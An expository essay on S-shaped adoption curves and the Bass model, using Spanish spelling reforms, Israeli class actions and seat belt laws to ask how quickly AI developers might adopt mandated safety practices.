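# How long after a law safety norms take hold: the S-shaped adoption curve and AI developers

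## Norms, laws and the S-shaped curve

The S-shaped adoption curve plots the share of people or organisations that have taken up a new practice against time. Few adopt at first, then many do within a short span, and then the curve flattens because few potential adopters remain. The level at which it flattens, called the saturation level, may be well below 100%. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2009) lists very different examples of the curve: YouTube videos that spread over a few weeks, hybrid corn that took two decades to cover the farms of Iowa, and Christianity in the Roman Empire.

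Legal change often follows the same path. Engel and Weinshall's *Diffusion of Legal Innovations* (2022), a review of research on how new rules, interpretations and remedies come into use, describes a curve that rises only after a delay and later levels off. The delay is odd in textbook economics, where a new law changes people's incentives and they should respond as soon as it takes effect. Engel, Klement and Weinshall (2017), in a case study also titled *Diffusion of Legal Innovations*, use the phrase "The legislator speaks and nobody listens" for the outcome that such models rule out. They observed that outcome in Israel, where law firms hardly used a new class-action procedure for almost a year.

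This pattern may not predict how long AI developers take to adopt safety practices. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The older record covers populations of millions, but there are only a couple of dozen of these firms, and a firm can rewrite a policy much faster than a population can change a habit. Since 2023 several of them have voluntarily published safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as documents on how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced systems, and binding law has begun to follow.

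No fitted adoption curve for developers' safety practices has turned up in preprints or on the open web, though a journal may hold one. The comparison made in the following sections is therefore a new one, with no published estimate to lean on. Even for AI technologies themselves, *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a limited number of formal models of spread. The nearest thing to a fitted curve for a documentation practice is in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which covers about 32,000 model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses, performance and risks. It fits straight lines to the rate at which developers fill in each section of the card over time, and a straight line has neither a slow start nor a ceiling. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share of models with a card at 67% on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That is one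 point, not a curve. (The same study does find S-curves, but in the growth of families of related models.)

### What changes when a law changes

Suppose a parliament requires every chemical plant to write a spill plan and rehearse it twice a year. The written law changes on a single day. Lawyers call this de jure reform, and on a graph it appears as a vertical step.

The plants then write their plans. This is formal adoption, which means publishing, signing or setting up what a rule requires, whether or not conduct changes. A consultant can write a spill plan in a week, so formal adoption might reach nearly every plant within months. Compliance, which means that the crews hold the rehearsals, could take five years and stall at 70%. Internalisation, if it happens, comes last. The crews then rehearse because they see it as part of running a plant, and they would continue if the inspectorate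 closed.

So one reform can have several curves, each with its own date and saturation level. A researcher who counts plans will conclude that the law worked in the first year, while one who attends rehearsals will find the industry still changing in the fifth. Neither is mistaken, but they would give very different answers about how long the law took. Because plans are far easier to count than rehearsals, researchers tend to record the fastest curve.

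Internalisation is even harder to observe, because managers who believe in a safety practice and managers who follow it only because of inspections behave alike while inspections continue. One sign of internalisation is how people respond to the next practice of the same kind. Rossman compares women in poor countries who were offered intrauterine devices in the 1960s with American women who were offered a new contraceptive ring in the 2000s. The intrauterine device came with the unfamiliar idea that women should plan their own fertility, whereas Americans already took scientific birth control for granted, so the ring only had to compete with other products.

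A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras is complying with the law without following a norm, while one who slows down on an empty road at night has probably internalised the limit. Norms can also form before laws. If most people already behaved as a new law requires before parliament passed it, the adoption curve was nearly complete by then, and measuring from the vote would credit the law with a change that had mostly already happened.

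The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses "adoption" for the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, and "diffusion" for the wider social process that raises the level of use. An S-curve plots diffusion, which rises as individual adopters each switch from no to yes on some date.

### The logistic curve and the Bass equation

Research on how innovations spread goes back to Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's 1943 study of hybrid corn in Iowa. Hybrid seed gave better harvests but did not breed true, so farmers who switched had to buy seed every spring and carry more debt. According to Rossman, most farmers said in later interviews that they made their final decision only after seeing the seed work for neighbours. The sociologist Everett Rogers gathered this and many other studies into *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard text of the field. He drew the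 number of new adopters in each period as a bell curve and the running total as an S. He called roughly the first 3% of adopters innovators, who take their cue from outside the group.

The simplest equation with this shape is the logistic:

dF/dt = kF(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows. A larger constant k makes adoption faster. Growth is fastest when F is one half. It is slow when F is small, because there are few adopters to copy, and slow again when F is near 1, because few people remain to copy them.

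The solution is F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date at which half have adopted. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, F/(1 − F), equals e^(k(t − t₀)). This ratio is 1/9 when 10% have adopted and 9 when 90% have, so it grows 81-fold in between. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k, which is almost nine years if k is 0.5 per year and a little over two years if k is 2 per year.

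The logistic has one awkward property. If F is zero, growth is zero, and nothing ever begins. Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, dealt with this by adding a source of adoption that does not depend on earlier adopters, and tested the result on sales of eleven kinds of household goods. The Bass equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F, t and dF/dt mean what they did before. The factor (1 − F) is the share still to adopt, and (p + qF) is the rate at which each of those remaining adopts. The constant p measures outside influence, such as advertising or a legal duty, which acts on everyone from the first day, whatever others do. The constant q measures peer influence, which grows in proportion to the share who have already adopted. Both are rates, measured here per year. Setting p to zero gives the logistic again, with q in place of k.

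*The diffusion of legal innovation* (2020) applied this equation to the spread of legal rules between countries and found a good fit more often than not. But the adopters in that study are legislatures, and a legislature copying its neighbour's statute is quite different from a citizen or company starting to obey one.

The Bass equation yields an S only when q is larger than p. Differentiating it once more shows that growth speeds up whenever q − p − 2qF is positive, and F is zero at the start. If q exceeds p, growth accelerates until F reaches (q − p)/(2q), at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). That level is always below one half, and close to it only when p is small relative to q. If p is equal to q or larger, growth is fastest at the start and slows from then on. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn describe the same two patterns in sales, which either climb to a peak and then fall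 or start at their peak, as with a blockbuster film.

If p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, only 1% of the population a year would adopt unprompted, and nearly all the pressure to adopt comes from peers. Adoption grows fastest after about 7.7 years (ln(50)/0.51), when 49% have adopted and another 13% are joining each year. These values of p and q are ordinary for a consumer product. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a summary of marketing research, gives average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and of q between 0.38 and 0.53.

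Values of p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 could represent an inspectorate that presses every firm from the outset while firms still influence one another somewhat. Growth is then fastest at the start, at 50% a year, so the curve has no slow onset.

| Years since the start | Mostly peer influence (p = 0.01, q = 0.5) | Mostly outside influence (p = 0.5, q = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 43% |
| 2 | 3% | 71% |
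| 3 | 7% | 86% |
| 5 | 19% | 97% |
| 10 | 76% | over 99% |
| 15 | 98% | over 99% |

A strictly enforced law should therefore remove the S-shape from the adoption curve. The law binds each firm regardless of what its rivals do, which is what a high p means, so adoption should rise steeply from the start and then level off. Rossman cites evidence of this from American cities, where civil service reform spread through peer influence only where the state government had not ordered it.

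Rossman also argues that outside pressure works quickly only on practices that people already regard as legitimate. Audiences applaud all at once because everyone knows that applause is proper and when to give it. Booing builds slowly because each person waits to hear whether others will boo first. Doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline quickly because they already knew what antibiotics were and how to judge one. On this account, a law that requires something unfamiliar may make everyone aware of the requirement immediately and still leave most of them waiting to see what their peers do. A penalty clause is therefore not enough to produce a high p, and adoption can start slowly even under a strict law.

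### Three routes to an S

Differences in how quickly people adopt are not enough to explain why adoption starts slowly, though they are a common explanation. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2009, proved that if each person adopts after some delay, at a constant rate of their own, the total never forms an S, whatever the mix of rates. The quick ones go first, which leaves fewer and slower people, so the flow of new adopters can only shrink. For growth to speed up, something has to change as adoption proceeds, and Young distinguishes three ways adopters can cause that change.

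In contagion, people adopt after contact with someone who has adopted. The standard model is the Bass equation, in which p is the rate at which people adopt independently and q is the rate at which they adopt through contact. Young let both rates vary from person to person in any combination. The one restriction that remained was that growth cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted.

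The second route depends on conformity thresholds. Each person adopts a practice once a certain share of the group has done so, and that share differs from person to person. Young builds here on work by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in the 1970s. Only the practice's popularity matters, not how well it has turned out. Suppose one of ten firms will adopt unprompted, another will adopt after one other firm has, another after two, and so on up to nine. All ten will then adopt in turn. But if the firm that needed one predecessor instead needs two, only the first firm will adopt, although the ten firms are almost exactly as willing as before. Small differences among the lowest thresholds can therefore determine whether the whole group adopts or almost no one does.

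Large populations can also stall. Adoption stops once everyone whose threshold has been met has adopted. In one of Young's examples, thresholds are spread widely around an average of 50%, and adoption levels off at 50%. The example implies that about a third of the population would still adopt if enough others did so first. When Young sets the average at 10% with a narrow spread, adoption takes off faster than exponentially.

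A chain of this kind sustains itself once it passes a tipping point, which economists have looked for in the laboratory. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler describe on VoxEU, an economics site, an experiment with 54 groups of 20 people. Players paid a penalty for choosing differently from most of their group, while their preferences drifted, publicly and on a known schedule, from the old option to a new one. The researchers set the penalties and rewards so that switching became worthwhile once a given share of the group had switched. With that share at 43%, none of six groups switched. At most a fifth of the players abandoned the old norm at any one time, even when nearly all of them would have preferred the new one. With the share lowered to 30% or 23%, eleven of twelve groups switched. With the share still at 43%, ten of twelve groups switched when the researchers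 held a poll or published what people currently preferred.

Players with fixed penalties differ greatly from companies with shareholders, but the group size is comparable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twenty companies that have promised to publish a safety framework. The poll result also suggests that a law could work without punishing anyone, by letting each party know that the others want the change too.

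Young's remaining route is learning from others' results. People hold off until they have seen enough evidence that the practice pays. Young gives each person a resistance level, the amount of accumulated experience among earlier adopters that it takes to bring them round:

r = τ(c − m) / β(μ − c)

In the numerator, c is what the practice costs that person, m is the benefit they expected beforehand, and τ is how firmly they held that expectation. In the denominator, μ is the true average benefit and β measures how many other people's results they hear about. People wait longest if they are firmly pessimistic, hear about few results, or stand to gain little. Adoption by this route always slows down at the very beginning, because the few initial optimists have all adopted while the evidence from their trials is still thin. Later it can accelerate sharply, and it can keep accelerating well past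 the halfway mark.

Practices can spread through learning only when others can see the results, as a farmer can see how a neighbour's corn grows. If a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and no disaster follows, its rivals learn very little, because there might have been no disaster anyway. If safety practices spread among AI developers, contagion and conformity seem likelier routes than learning.

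It is difficult to identify the route from the curve alone. Young plots a Bass curve beside one that no contagion process could produce, and the two look nearly the same. The proofs also assume a very large population whose members meet at random. Among twelve companies, each adoption raises the total by about eight percentage points, and any claim that growth is speeding up or slowing down depends on two or three dates.

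An S-shaped compliance curve after a law can also arise without peer influence. Young mentions a separate family of models in which adoption follows an outside variable, such as a falling price. Each person buys when the price drops below what the product is worth to them, and the curve can take almost any shape. A rising chance of a fine can have the same effect as a falling price. If an inspectorate begins with warnings, hires staff for three years and only then starts to prosecute, compliance may well follow an S-curve even if firms don't influence one another.

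### Why the early part of a curve hides its ceiling

People usually want a forecast while adoption is still under way, when the curve gives the least information about where it will end. A logistic curve with saturation level M grows at the rate kF(1 − F/M), where F is now the share of the whole population. While F is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1, so M has almost no effect and the curve is practically exponential.

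Suppose two practices both start at 1% adoption and grow with k = 0.5 per year, but one will level off at 100% and the other at 50%. After four years they stand at 6.9% and 6.6%, a gap of less than a tenth of one firm in an industry of twenty. After eight years they stand at 36% and 26%, and the difference becomes obvious only around year twelve, at 80% and 45%. The Israeli class actions are a real example of the early stage, when the ceiling is hard to see, since filings were still growing exponentially when the data ended in 2012.

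Lilien and colleagues say that estimating p, q and the ceiling together takes at least four observations. They warn that the estimates become good only after several periods of actual sales, when the company has already made its main investments. They advise getting the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of what people intend to buy. They also note that the published values of p and q come mostly from products that succeeded, so a forecast based on them assumes success.

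For a legal duty, the natural outside source for the ceiling on formal adoption is the list of companies the law covers, provided the list stays stable as new firms enter and old ones merge. No such list exists for compliance or internalisation, and their ceilings can be seen only once the curves have flattened.

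## Two measured curves: Spanish spelling and Israeli class actions

Drawing an adoption curve requires counting the same act in the same way for years, which printed books and court records make possible. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) uses books published between 1800 and 2008 to track 2,541 changes of spelling and usage in Spanish and English. *Diffusion of Legal Innovations* (Engel, Klement and Weinshall) uses court records to track every class action that Israeli law firms filed in the first years of a new law. The Royal Spanish Academy told writers how to spell, whereas the Israeli law only allowed lawyers to file class actions, and the two curves look quite different.

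### Spelling with and without an authority

The books come from Google's scanned collection, which holds about 4% of all books ever printed. Amato and colleagues sorted the changes by who, if anyone, promoted them. The Academy, which has overseen the Spanish language since 1713, prescribed 23 of them in reforms of 1815, 1884, 1911 and 1954. In 1815, for example, it replaced "quando" (when) with "cuando". Another 900 are American spellings such as "center", which Noah Webster promoted in his dictionaries from the early nineteenth century but had no power to impose. The other 1,618 spread without any authority promoting them. Nearly all of these are Spanish verbs whose past subjunctive can end in either -ra or -se. The -se ending fell from about 80% of uses to about 20% over two centuries.

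The model is short enough to give in full. Each year's writers use either the old form or the new one. A small share of them, c, are committed to one form whatever happens. Among the rest, a share γ (gamma) follows the authority, and everyone else picks a form at random from what is already in print, so a form with 60% of current uses has a 60% chance of being picked. If the authority backs the new form and the committed writers cling to the old one, then

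n(t + 1) = (1 − c)[γ + (1 − γ)n(t)]

where n(t) is the new form's share in year t. When no authority takes sides, the committed writers favour the new form instead and supply nearly all of the push.

Copying in this model has little in common with peer influence in the Bass equation. Writers who copy at random reproduce the current mix, so on average they don't change the share and only slow adoption. γ corresponds to Bass's p (outside influence), and the model has no equivalent of q (peer influence). It therefore cannot produce an S-shaped curve. Once an authority has ruled, growth is fastest in the first year and slows after that.

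In the best fit for the Academy's reforms, γ is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of uncommitted writers follow the Academy each year. For the American spellings γ is 0.02, and for the unregulated changes it is 0.003 in one case and practically zero in the others. Amato and colleagues also fitted γ separately for each pair of forms, and the values for the three groups differed far more than chance would explain.

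### What the fitted values imply

The gap between the current share and its final level shrinks each year by the factor A = (1 − c)(1 − γ). Half of the gap has therefore closed after ln 2/(−ln A) years. For the Academy, with c at 0.006, that works out at 3.0 years. For the American dictionaries, with c at 0.003, it is 29.9 years. The final level is (1 − c)γ/(1 − A), or 97% under the Academy and 87% under the dictionaries. The fitted values give these shares for the new form:

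| Years since the starting point | Academy reforms | American dictionaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 51% |
| 3 | 69% | 52% |
| 5 | 80% | 54% |
| 10 | 92% | 58% |
| 30 | 97% | 69% |

The table starts counting at the year of the reform for the Academy, but for each American spelling it starts at the year that spelling overtook its British rival. The American spellings therefore all start at 50%, and the figure of 30 years leaves out the first half of the change. The years of overtaking are scattered between 1800 and 2000, and the singular "behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before the plural did. Counted from Webster's first large dictionary, in 1828, the change often took much longer than 30 years.

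The speed of change depends on the share of committed writers as well as on γ. The Spanish adverb "sólo" (only), with an accent, gained on the unaccented "solo" at a rate that also closes half the gap in about 30 years, although its γ is just 0.003. In the model, that speed comes from the 2% of writers who were committed to the accent. For the -ra ending, where γ is practically zero and committed writers are rarer, the fit implies that closing half the gap takes nearly 140 years.

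The most important number in the table is the 42% at the top, the average share of uses that the new spellings already had in the year the Academy adopted them. (The data are annual, so some of those books may have come out after the announcement.) The change was well under way when the Academy ruled on it, and any slow onset came before the rule. A historian who looked only at the years from the reform onward would see a steep rise that flattens, not an S, and might conclude that an official rule takes effect within a few years.

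This also makes it harder to say how much the reforms achieved. A spelling that had reached 42% unaided would have been near the steepest part of a logistic curve even without a reform. The best evidence that the Academy mattered is that the curves for four reforms spread over 140 years line up when Amato and colleagues shift them to a common reform date. But the curves could also line up because the Academy always acted at the same stage of a change, and there is no comparison group of similar Spanish spellings that it left alone. The study also includes only changes that happened, so it would leave out a reform that writers ignored, just as the published Bass values leave out failed products.

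The switch to the new spelling took about the same time after the 1815 reform, for which the collection has 59 books, as after the 1954 reform, for which it has 2,774. The number of people who have to change may therefore matter little when they all look to one recognised authority, which is relevant to AI development, an industry with a couple of dozen firms. The last 3% of uses never switched, but much of this was not disobedience, since many of these uses are in reprints and historical documents, such as a 1954 edition of papers on a revolution of 1809.

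### Class actions in Israel

In a class action, one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone who suffered the same wrong, and the outcome binds them all unless they opt out. Before 2006, Israel allowed these suits only in certain fields, such as banking and insurance, and lawyers had filed 215 in 18 years. The Class Action Law of March 2006 considerably widened the permitted grounds, especially in consumer protection.

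These lawyers, more than any other group, should respond to a new incentive at once. They decide which cases to bring and often look for a plaintiff afterwards. They bear most of the cost and collect a fee, set by the court, if they win or settle. Anyone can see every filing and outcome in an online register.

Yet the response was slow. By August 2012, 470 law firms had filed 2,057 suits, but only 312 of them (15%) came in the first 1,000 days, almost half of the period. After that, the running total grew roughly exponentially until the data ended.

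The running total, however, combines new adopters with repeat filings. A firm adopts the procedure when it files its first suit, but its later suits also add to the total. Of the 470 firms, 279 filed exactly once, while the three busiest filed 446 suits between them, over a fifth of the total. From about day 1,000, new firms adopted the procedure at a fairly constant rate, so a curve of the number of firms would be close to a straight line, as an S-curve is near its middle. The curve of total suits was still bending upwards because earlier adopters kept filing.

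### Copying others or learning from their results

Engel, Klement and Weinshall wanted to know whether firms filed because others were filing or because others were getting paid. They built a table of nearly a million rows, one for each firm on each day, and estimated the chance that a firm would file on a given day. The explanatory variables included the number of suits all firms had filed so far and the success rate, meaning the share of closed cases in which the lawyer received any fee. For later suits, they added the firm's own success rate.

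The timing of the results helps to separate the two motives. Court cases take years, and only 37 had closed by day 1,000. Before then, a firm could see that others were filing but could learn very little about whether it paid. Yet over those 1,000 days, a firm's estimated chance of filing its first suit on a given day rose from about 1.5 in 10,000 when nobody had filed to about twice that once there were 100 suits on the register. If firms had been waiting for results, the number of suits should have made no difference.

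Over the full period, the results of suits mattered more. When the researchers added the success rate to the estimate for first suits, the effect of the number of filings shrank by more than half and became only marginally significant, and when they added the average fee as well, it was indistinguishable from zero. After accounting for the success rate, the size of the fee did not attract firms either, perhaps because it is easier to hear that a colleague won than how much the colleague earned. When first and later suits were analyzed together, the number of suits, the general success rate and the firm's own success rate each had a separate effect.

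So there is good evidence that firms learn from results. The evidence that they copy each other is weaker, at least for first suits, because it comes mainly from the early period. The number of past suits can only rise, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that rose steadily in those years, such as lawyers' familiarity with the statute. A lawyer who sees twenty competitors file can also reasonably infer that all twenty judged the suits worth filing, and we can't distinguish that inference from mere imitation using the study's data. The study also leaves out firms that never filed, which would show where adoption stops.

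### Where the filings levelled off

Later counts come from the Israeli inter-ministerial team's *דו"ח הצוות הבין-משרדי לבחינת ההסדרים הקבועים בחוק תובענות ייצוגיות, התשס"ו-2006* (2023), an official review of the law that gives the number of class actions filed each year. The first six yearly figures add up to 2,056, almost exactly the total in the earlier study.

| Year | Suits filed | Year | Suits filed |
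| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 28 | 2015 | 1,455 |
| 2008 | 98 | 2016 | 1,558 |
| 2009 | 162 | 2017 | 1,453 |
| 2010 | 335 | 2018 | 1,259 |
| 2011 | 613 | 2019 | 890 |
| 2012 | 820 | 2020 | 2,253 |
| 2013 | 1,019 | 2021 | 1,510 |
| 2014 | 1,245 | 2022 | 1,669 |

Up to 2017, yearly filings follow an S-curve fairly closely. They rose by 83% in 2011, 34% in 2012, 24% in 2013 and 7% in 2016, and then dipped. If the ceiling was 1,500 a year, filings passed 10% of it in 2009, 50% between 2011 and 2012, and 90% between 2014 and 2015. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore took about six years, after two years in which very little happened. *The Israeli Public Class Action Fund*, a book chapter on the law, reports that the total number of civil suits stayed fairly stable over the same period, so a general rise in litigation does not explain the climb.

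The slowdown had begun before the study's data ended. It is hard to see in a running total, which keeps getting steeper as long as each year brings more suits than the last. Extending the growth of 2010 to 2012 for four more years would have given a forecast of about 4,900 suits in 2016, three times the actual number.

Borrowing a ceiling from another country would have produced the opposite error, a ceiling that was too low. *Class Actions in the United States and Israel* (Klement and Klonoff, 2018) gives a very rough figure of 12,500 American filings a year for 319 million people. At that rate, Israel, with about eight million people, would have some 310 a year. Israeli filings passed that number in 2010 and later rose to nearly five times as many. One likely reason is that filing a class action in Israel was free at the time, while other civil plaintiffs paid 2.5% of the value of their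 claim.

Class action filings fell in 2018 and 2019, which the inter-ministerial team attributes to court fees that took effect in 2018. The Global Legal Post's *Israel* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives the fee as 18,615 shekels (about 5,900 dollars) in the district courts. Suits over access for people with disabilities were exempt, and their share of filings rose from 1.4% in 2017 to 30% in 2019 and 49% in 2020. Many of the 2020 suits accused businesses of failing to publish accessibility information online during the pandemic. Lawyers had taken years to adopt the class action, but once they knew the procedure, a change in its cost quickly redirected much of their work.

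Filings have not settled at a stable level since. The Global Legal Post reports about 2,800 in 2023, and Schiff and Ziv's *Overview of Israeli Class Actions in 2026* reports more than 2,200 a year now. Parliament may still limit filings directly. A government bill to amend the law, *הצעת חוק תובענות ייצוגיות (תיקון מס' 16), התשפ"ד-2024* (2024), would limit each plaintiff to five class actions a year and protect very small businesses from class actions entirely. The bill was still going through parliament when The Legal 500 published its 2026 guide.

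All these figures count the use of a procedure, but the law's purpose was to enforce people's rights. In research that the inter-ministerial team cites, only about 22% of the suits that ended between 2016 and 2021 had a good outcome for the people they represented. In most of the rest, the plaintiff withdrew or the court threw the case out. The team regards baseless suits as one of the main problems in the field, though it also heard that the threat of a class action makes companies check that they are obeying the law. A curve showing how well Israeli businesses obey the law would be far more interesting than the curve of filings, but nobody keeps a register of that.

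### Why a duty and an option give different curves

A writer who still wrote "quando" after 1815 was misspelling it and had nothing to learn by waiting. An Israeli law firm in 2007 had good reason to wait, because other firms' suits would show how judges read the new law and how often they awarded fees, and it could find all of this in the register for free. The first firms to sue bore the expense of producing information that everyone else then used. When a law offers an option, each party does best if somebody else tries it first, so few will use it until others have. In Bass's terms, an option has a small p and a large q, which produces an S-curve, while a duty has a large p and should not produce one.

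The ceilings differ too. Anyone can file class actions repeatedly, so the number of people bound by the law doesn't cap the number of filings. The Israeli figures also changed with fees, exemptions and the number of grievances.

The spread of laws from country to country counts as optional adoption, since in most cases no one can order a parliament to copy its neighbour. *The diffusion of legal innovation*, by Shur-Ofry, Fibich and colleagues, found that the Bass model often fits this spread well. That is what one would expect if parliaments wait for one another, but a good fit alone cannot show that they do. The researchers propose using the fitted constants to measure how strongly countries influence each other and to make tentative forecasts of a rule's further spread. Rossman's comparison of ordered and optional reform in American cities is a cleaner test of peer influence.

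Spanish spelling and Israeli litigation differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Adopting a new spelling takes almost no effort, and writers gain by spelling as everyone else does. The new spelling was also familiar by the time the Academy prescribed it. A class action takes months of work that may never earn a fee, and the new procedure started from close to zero. An unfamiliar duty that required a lot of work might well be adopted slowly at first too. On the other hand, Amato and colleagues describe no punishment for writers who ignored the Academy, so a recognised authority can apparently bring about quick change without fines, at least when obeying takes little effort.

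For AI developers, this means the share already following a practice when a law takes effect matters as much as the law's date. Suppose eight of twenty developers run a certain safety test when a law first requires it. At the Academy's pace, about sixteen would be running it five years later, and the curve would have no slow start. If only one had been running the test when the law came, the Spanish case would offer little guidance, because Spanish writers never started from so low a share. *Diffusion of Legal Innovations The Case of Israeli Class Action*, a summary of the study by Engel, Klement and Weinshall-Margel, suggests that lawmakers who create options may need to steer the uptake themselves instead of waiting for it. One statute can both impose a duty and create an option. If it orders developers to publish a safety framework and also protects employees who report dangers, the frameworks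 could all appear within months, while employees could hold back until a colleague has reported something and kept their job.

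## Seat belt laws in Britain and the United States

Roadside observers can see whether drivers are wearing seat belts, so governments have counted compliance directly for decades. Britain and the United States both made carmakers fit front belts in the 1960s and later made people wear them. British drivers changed their behaviour within about a month, but American belt use climbed for some thirty years and has levelled off at a lower rate than Britain's.

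### Britain: a decade of bills, then a month

Before Britain made wearing seat belts compulsory, it tried persuasion, including television advertisements in the 1970s that showed people being thrown through windscreens. Jeremy Broughton, a government road researcher, puts belt use at about 30% in the mid-1970s and almost 40% by early 1982 (in the workshop volume *Strategies to increase the use of restraint systems*, ed. Hagenzieker, 1991). A logistic curve through 30% in 1975 and 37% in 1982 has a growth rate k of only 0.045 per year and would not reach 95% until about 2060.

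Meanwhile, Parliament failed at least eight times between 1973 and 1980 to pass a seat belt law, according to *Seat Belts*, a chronology by the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA. Several of these attempts had majority support. Ministers withdrew a bill in 1976 because only 99 members would be present for a vote that needed 100. In the next session, one bill won its second reading by 110 votes but later failed because too few members were present to vote, and another lost in the House of Lords by 55 to 53. The 1978 bill lapsed because of a general election. In 1981 Lord Nugent, the charity's president, secured an amendment to a transport bill that made seat belts compulsory for a three-year trial.

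Britain's seat belt law took effect on 31 January 1983. According to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament's proceedings, the share of drivers wearing belts was 36% to 38% through most of 1982, about 42% in December, 50% in January 1983, 93% in February and 95% in March. *Legislating for behaviour change*, a FutureLearn course page by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, also reports a rise from 37% in February 1982 to 93% a year later.

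The change took more than nine years from the first clause put before Parliament, but a month at most from the day wearing a belt became compulsory. Monthly surveys can't show whether it took a single day. The vote seems to have had little effect on belt use, which was almost flat for most of the year before the law came into force. If outside influence (p) alone moved drivers between the January and February surveys, p was about 24 per year, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example of a strict inspectorate.

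Fear of an immediate fine can't explain this, because the police had announced that they would not prosecute anyone for the first three months. Broughton, who calls British motorists "not notably law-abiding", credits the years of campaigns and failed bills. On this account, many people who didn't wear a belt already believed by 1983 that they should. The rate then held for decades, and the Department for Transport found 94.8% of drivers belted in 2021. Road Safety GB's *Report calls for modernised approach to tackle seat belt and mobile phone* (2025) describes a study by a road safety group, funded by a camera company, which concluded that the police under-detect the offence. One would expect high use under light policing if drivers had internalised the rule.

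### The United States: fifty legislatures

American governments tried equipment and incentives before they required people to wear seat belts. According to the National Academies, Congress offered states incentives to pass belt laws in 1973, and warning buzzers brought belt use to about 28% in some 1973 models. The gains did not last. Automotive Fleet (1977) reported a survey of drivers in 11 cities by the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which found that 29% of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, but only 20% of those in 1977 models did. NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* puts national belt use in 1983 at 14%.

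A federal rule of July 1984 prompted American states to pass seat belt laws. *Seat belt use laws and occupant crash protection in the United States* (Williams and Lund, 1986) explains that the rule would require air bags or automatic belts in new cars unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws that met certain criteria. New York passed the first law in 1984, and 26 states had laws by July 1986. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 1998* lists 49 states with laws.

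In the first US states to require seat belt use, it rose from under 20% to between 50% and 70% within a month, then fell below 50% in most of them. *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) lists New York surveys that found 16% use before the law, 57% a few months after it took effect and 46% by September 1985. Neither the logistic nor the Bass equation can produce that fall, because both assume that people who adopt a practice never give it up. That assumption is reasonable for purchases such as refrigerators, but drivers decide whether to wear a seat belt on every trip.

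| Period | British drivers | Americans in front seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1980s | 37% (February 1982) | 11% (1980) |
| 1983 | 95% (March) | 14% |
| 1990 | 93–94% | 49% |
| About 2000 | 91% (1999) | 70.7% (2000) |
| About 2010 | 95% (2009) | 84% (2011) |
| 2015 | – | 88.5% |
| 2021 | 94.8% | 90.4% |
| 2025 | – | 91.3% |

The later British figures come from the Department for Transport's *Seat belt wearing rates*, whose 1999 and 2009 surveys covered only England. The American figures come from Safety+Health's *NHTSA* and from NHTSA's *Occupant Protection* and *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). The survey methods changed, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

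### How steps add up to a smooth curve

The American column looks like ordinary diffusion, with a low start, a steep middle and a long flattening. But the states moved in steps. Let u be the share of people who wear belts without a law, j the jump when a law begins, and L(t) the share of the population living under a law in year t. If every state responds in the same way, national use is

N(t) = u + jL(t)

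If 15% of people wear seat belts in states without a law, and each law immediately raises its state's rate by 35 points, the national average climbs from 15% to 50% as the laws spread. Its curve has the same shape as the curve for the share of people covered by a law. If a few states legislate early, most in the middle and a few late, the national average follows an S-curve even though no individual state does. In a country of fifty equal states, each new law would raise the average by 0.7 points. That step would be too small to see in NHTSA's 2025 survey, which has a margin of error of about two points either way.

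A Bass curve fitted to the national average would describe when states passed their seat belt laws. It would also give a fairly high value for peer influence (q), which could be mistaken for evidence that drivers copied one another. Telling the two apart requires figures for each state, and the same will be true of American state AI laws that take effect on different dates.

Belt use can also rise sharply without a new law, as it did in parts of Canada. The national rate rose steadily from 36% in 1980 to 82% in 1990, and Brian Grant of Transport Canada, in Hagenzieker's volume, attributes the large yearly increases to individual provinces that passed a law or ran a major belt programme. The programmes probably mattered more, because the provinces that legislated in the 1980s had less than a quarter of the country's drivers. Use rose by about 60 points in two of them, New Brunswick and Newfoundland,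 according to Wagenaar and colleagues. If it rose as much in the others, new laws account for about 14 points of the 46-point national increase. Much of the rest came from places like Saskatchewan, where use had stayed around 55% for nearly a decade under an existing law. The province then combined policing with publicity, and use passed 90% within a few years.

### Primary and secondary enforcement

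Under a primary enforcement law, the police may stop a car because someone in it is not wearing a belt. Under secondary enforcement, they may issue a ticket for the belt only if they have stopped the car for something else, such as speeding. In 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws and 14 states had secondary ones. New Hampshire had no belt law for adults.

The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Safety Belts*, a systematic review, found that observed belt use was a median of 14 percentage points higher under primary laws than under secondary laws. The gap has since narrowed. NHTSA's guide to belt laws reports that use was 84% in states with primary laws and 73% in other states in 2004, and 92.2% and 89.5% in 2022. In 2025 the rates were 91.9% and 88.7%, with overlapping margins of error.

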